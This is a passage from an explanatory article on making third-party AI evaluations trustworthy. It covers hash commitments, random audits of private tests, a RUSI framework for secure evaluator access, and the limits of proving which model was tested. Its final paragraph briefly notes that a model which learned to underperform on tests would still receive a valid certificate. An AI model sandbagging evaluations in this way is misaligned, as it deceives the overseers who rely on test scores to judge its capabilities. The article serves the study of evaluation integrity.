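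On June 1, after the test, the evaluator publishes *T* and *r*. Anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the one from March. If they match, the evaluator didn't drop awkward questions or rewrite its rule on cheating after it saw the model, because nobody knows how to find a second file with the same hash.

A matching hash doesn't show that the developer had never seen the questions. The hash would be the same if the evaluator had emailed the developer the file before the test. Epoch AI could have published a hash of FrontierMath before OpenAI announced o3's score, and OpenAI would still have had most of the solutions.

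An evaluator could also cheat by committing to 20 tests and then revealing only the one with the most striking result. To prevent this, it could number its commitments in a public log and account for any it never opens.

If the evaluator hashes each question separately, it can reveal some and keep the rest secret. Rajore and colleagues use this to check the quality of a private test. An auditor picks *k* questions at random, and the evaluator must reveal those. If a share *g* of the questions is sound, the chance that the auditor finds no faults is about *gᵏ*. With 42% of FrontierMath's problems faulty, an auditor able to recognise the errors would have had only a 0.4% chance (0.58¹⁰) of finding none in a random sample of ten.

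### Security for deeper access

Most evaluators need ordinary security more urgently than new cryptography. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held three online workshops on the subject between October and December 2025. In total, 39 experts from developers, evaluators, governments and civil society contributed through the workshops and separate consultations. Google supported the project.

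*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the dangers of third-party access into seven categories: theft of the model, reconstruction of the methods behind it, tampering, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. It rates how much each kind of access adds to each danger, and finds permission to change a model's internals the riskiest. Even ordinary prompting gets a medium rating for theft, because someone could train a copy on the replies. The ratings are expert judgements, which the study calls indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

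For access to weights, the study recommends secure enclaves and workspaces from which nobody can export files. Other measures are more routine, such as hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. These would be worth having even without deep access. An expiring key might have cut short the three-week theft of METR's credits.

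Hurel and colleagues recommend session logs and reviews of evaluators' queries, which would help a developer notice someone copying its model. This conflicts with zero data retention, and the logs would also reveal the test to the developer. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to record only the time and volume of requests, while a third party held the text of the requests and opened it if something looked suspicious.

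The study's broader proposals are for developers, evaluators and policymakers to:

- agree on what terms like "adequate access" mean, perhaps using Charnock and colleagues' three levels, and on which tests need which level
- write shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending access, with help from cybersecurity specialists
- collect data on real incidents and use it to correct the risk ratings

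These are sensible steps, and the third would help replace expert guesses with evidence. But the study is about what outsiders might do with a developer's secrets. It is much less useful to an evaluator worried about keeping its questions secret, and it assigns every technical control to the developer.

### The right model and its true history

All these methods protect information during a test, but none can show that the developer supplied the right model. An attestation can establish that a model with a certain hash scored 30%, but the signature would be just as valid if the developer had loaded a weaker checkpoint.

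Schnabl and colleagues try to close this gap by also serving the public from enclaves, which would not run a model whose hash didn't match the tested model's. South and colleagues would let a user challenge the developer to prove that the tested model produced a particular answer. Either method could detect a swap between the test and the public release if the developer agreed to use it, but neither would reveal a more capable model that only the company's own staff can use.

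Training is even harder to verify. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof of training and measures its overhead on models with up to 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have. In principle, an enclave could search a developer's training data for copies of a secret test. But the developer would choose which data to load, and the search could miss reworded copies. The filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tested mostly missed such copies.

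A model that had learned to underperform on tests would still receive a valid certificate for its misleading score. Cryptography also can't establish whether a developer has reported every incident or whether its staff supervise a model's security work. To check those claims, an evaluator needs internal records and staff interviews, and it helps if the developer faces a penalty for lying.
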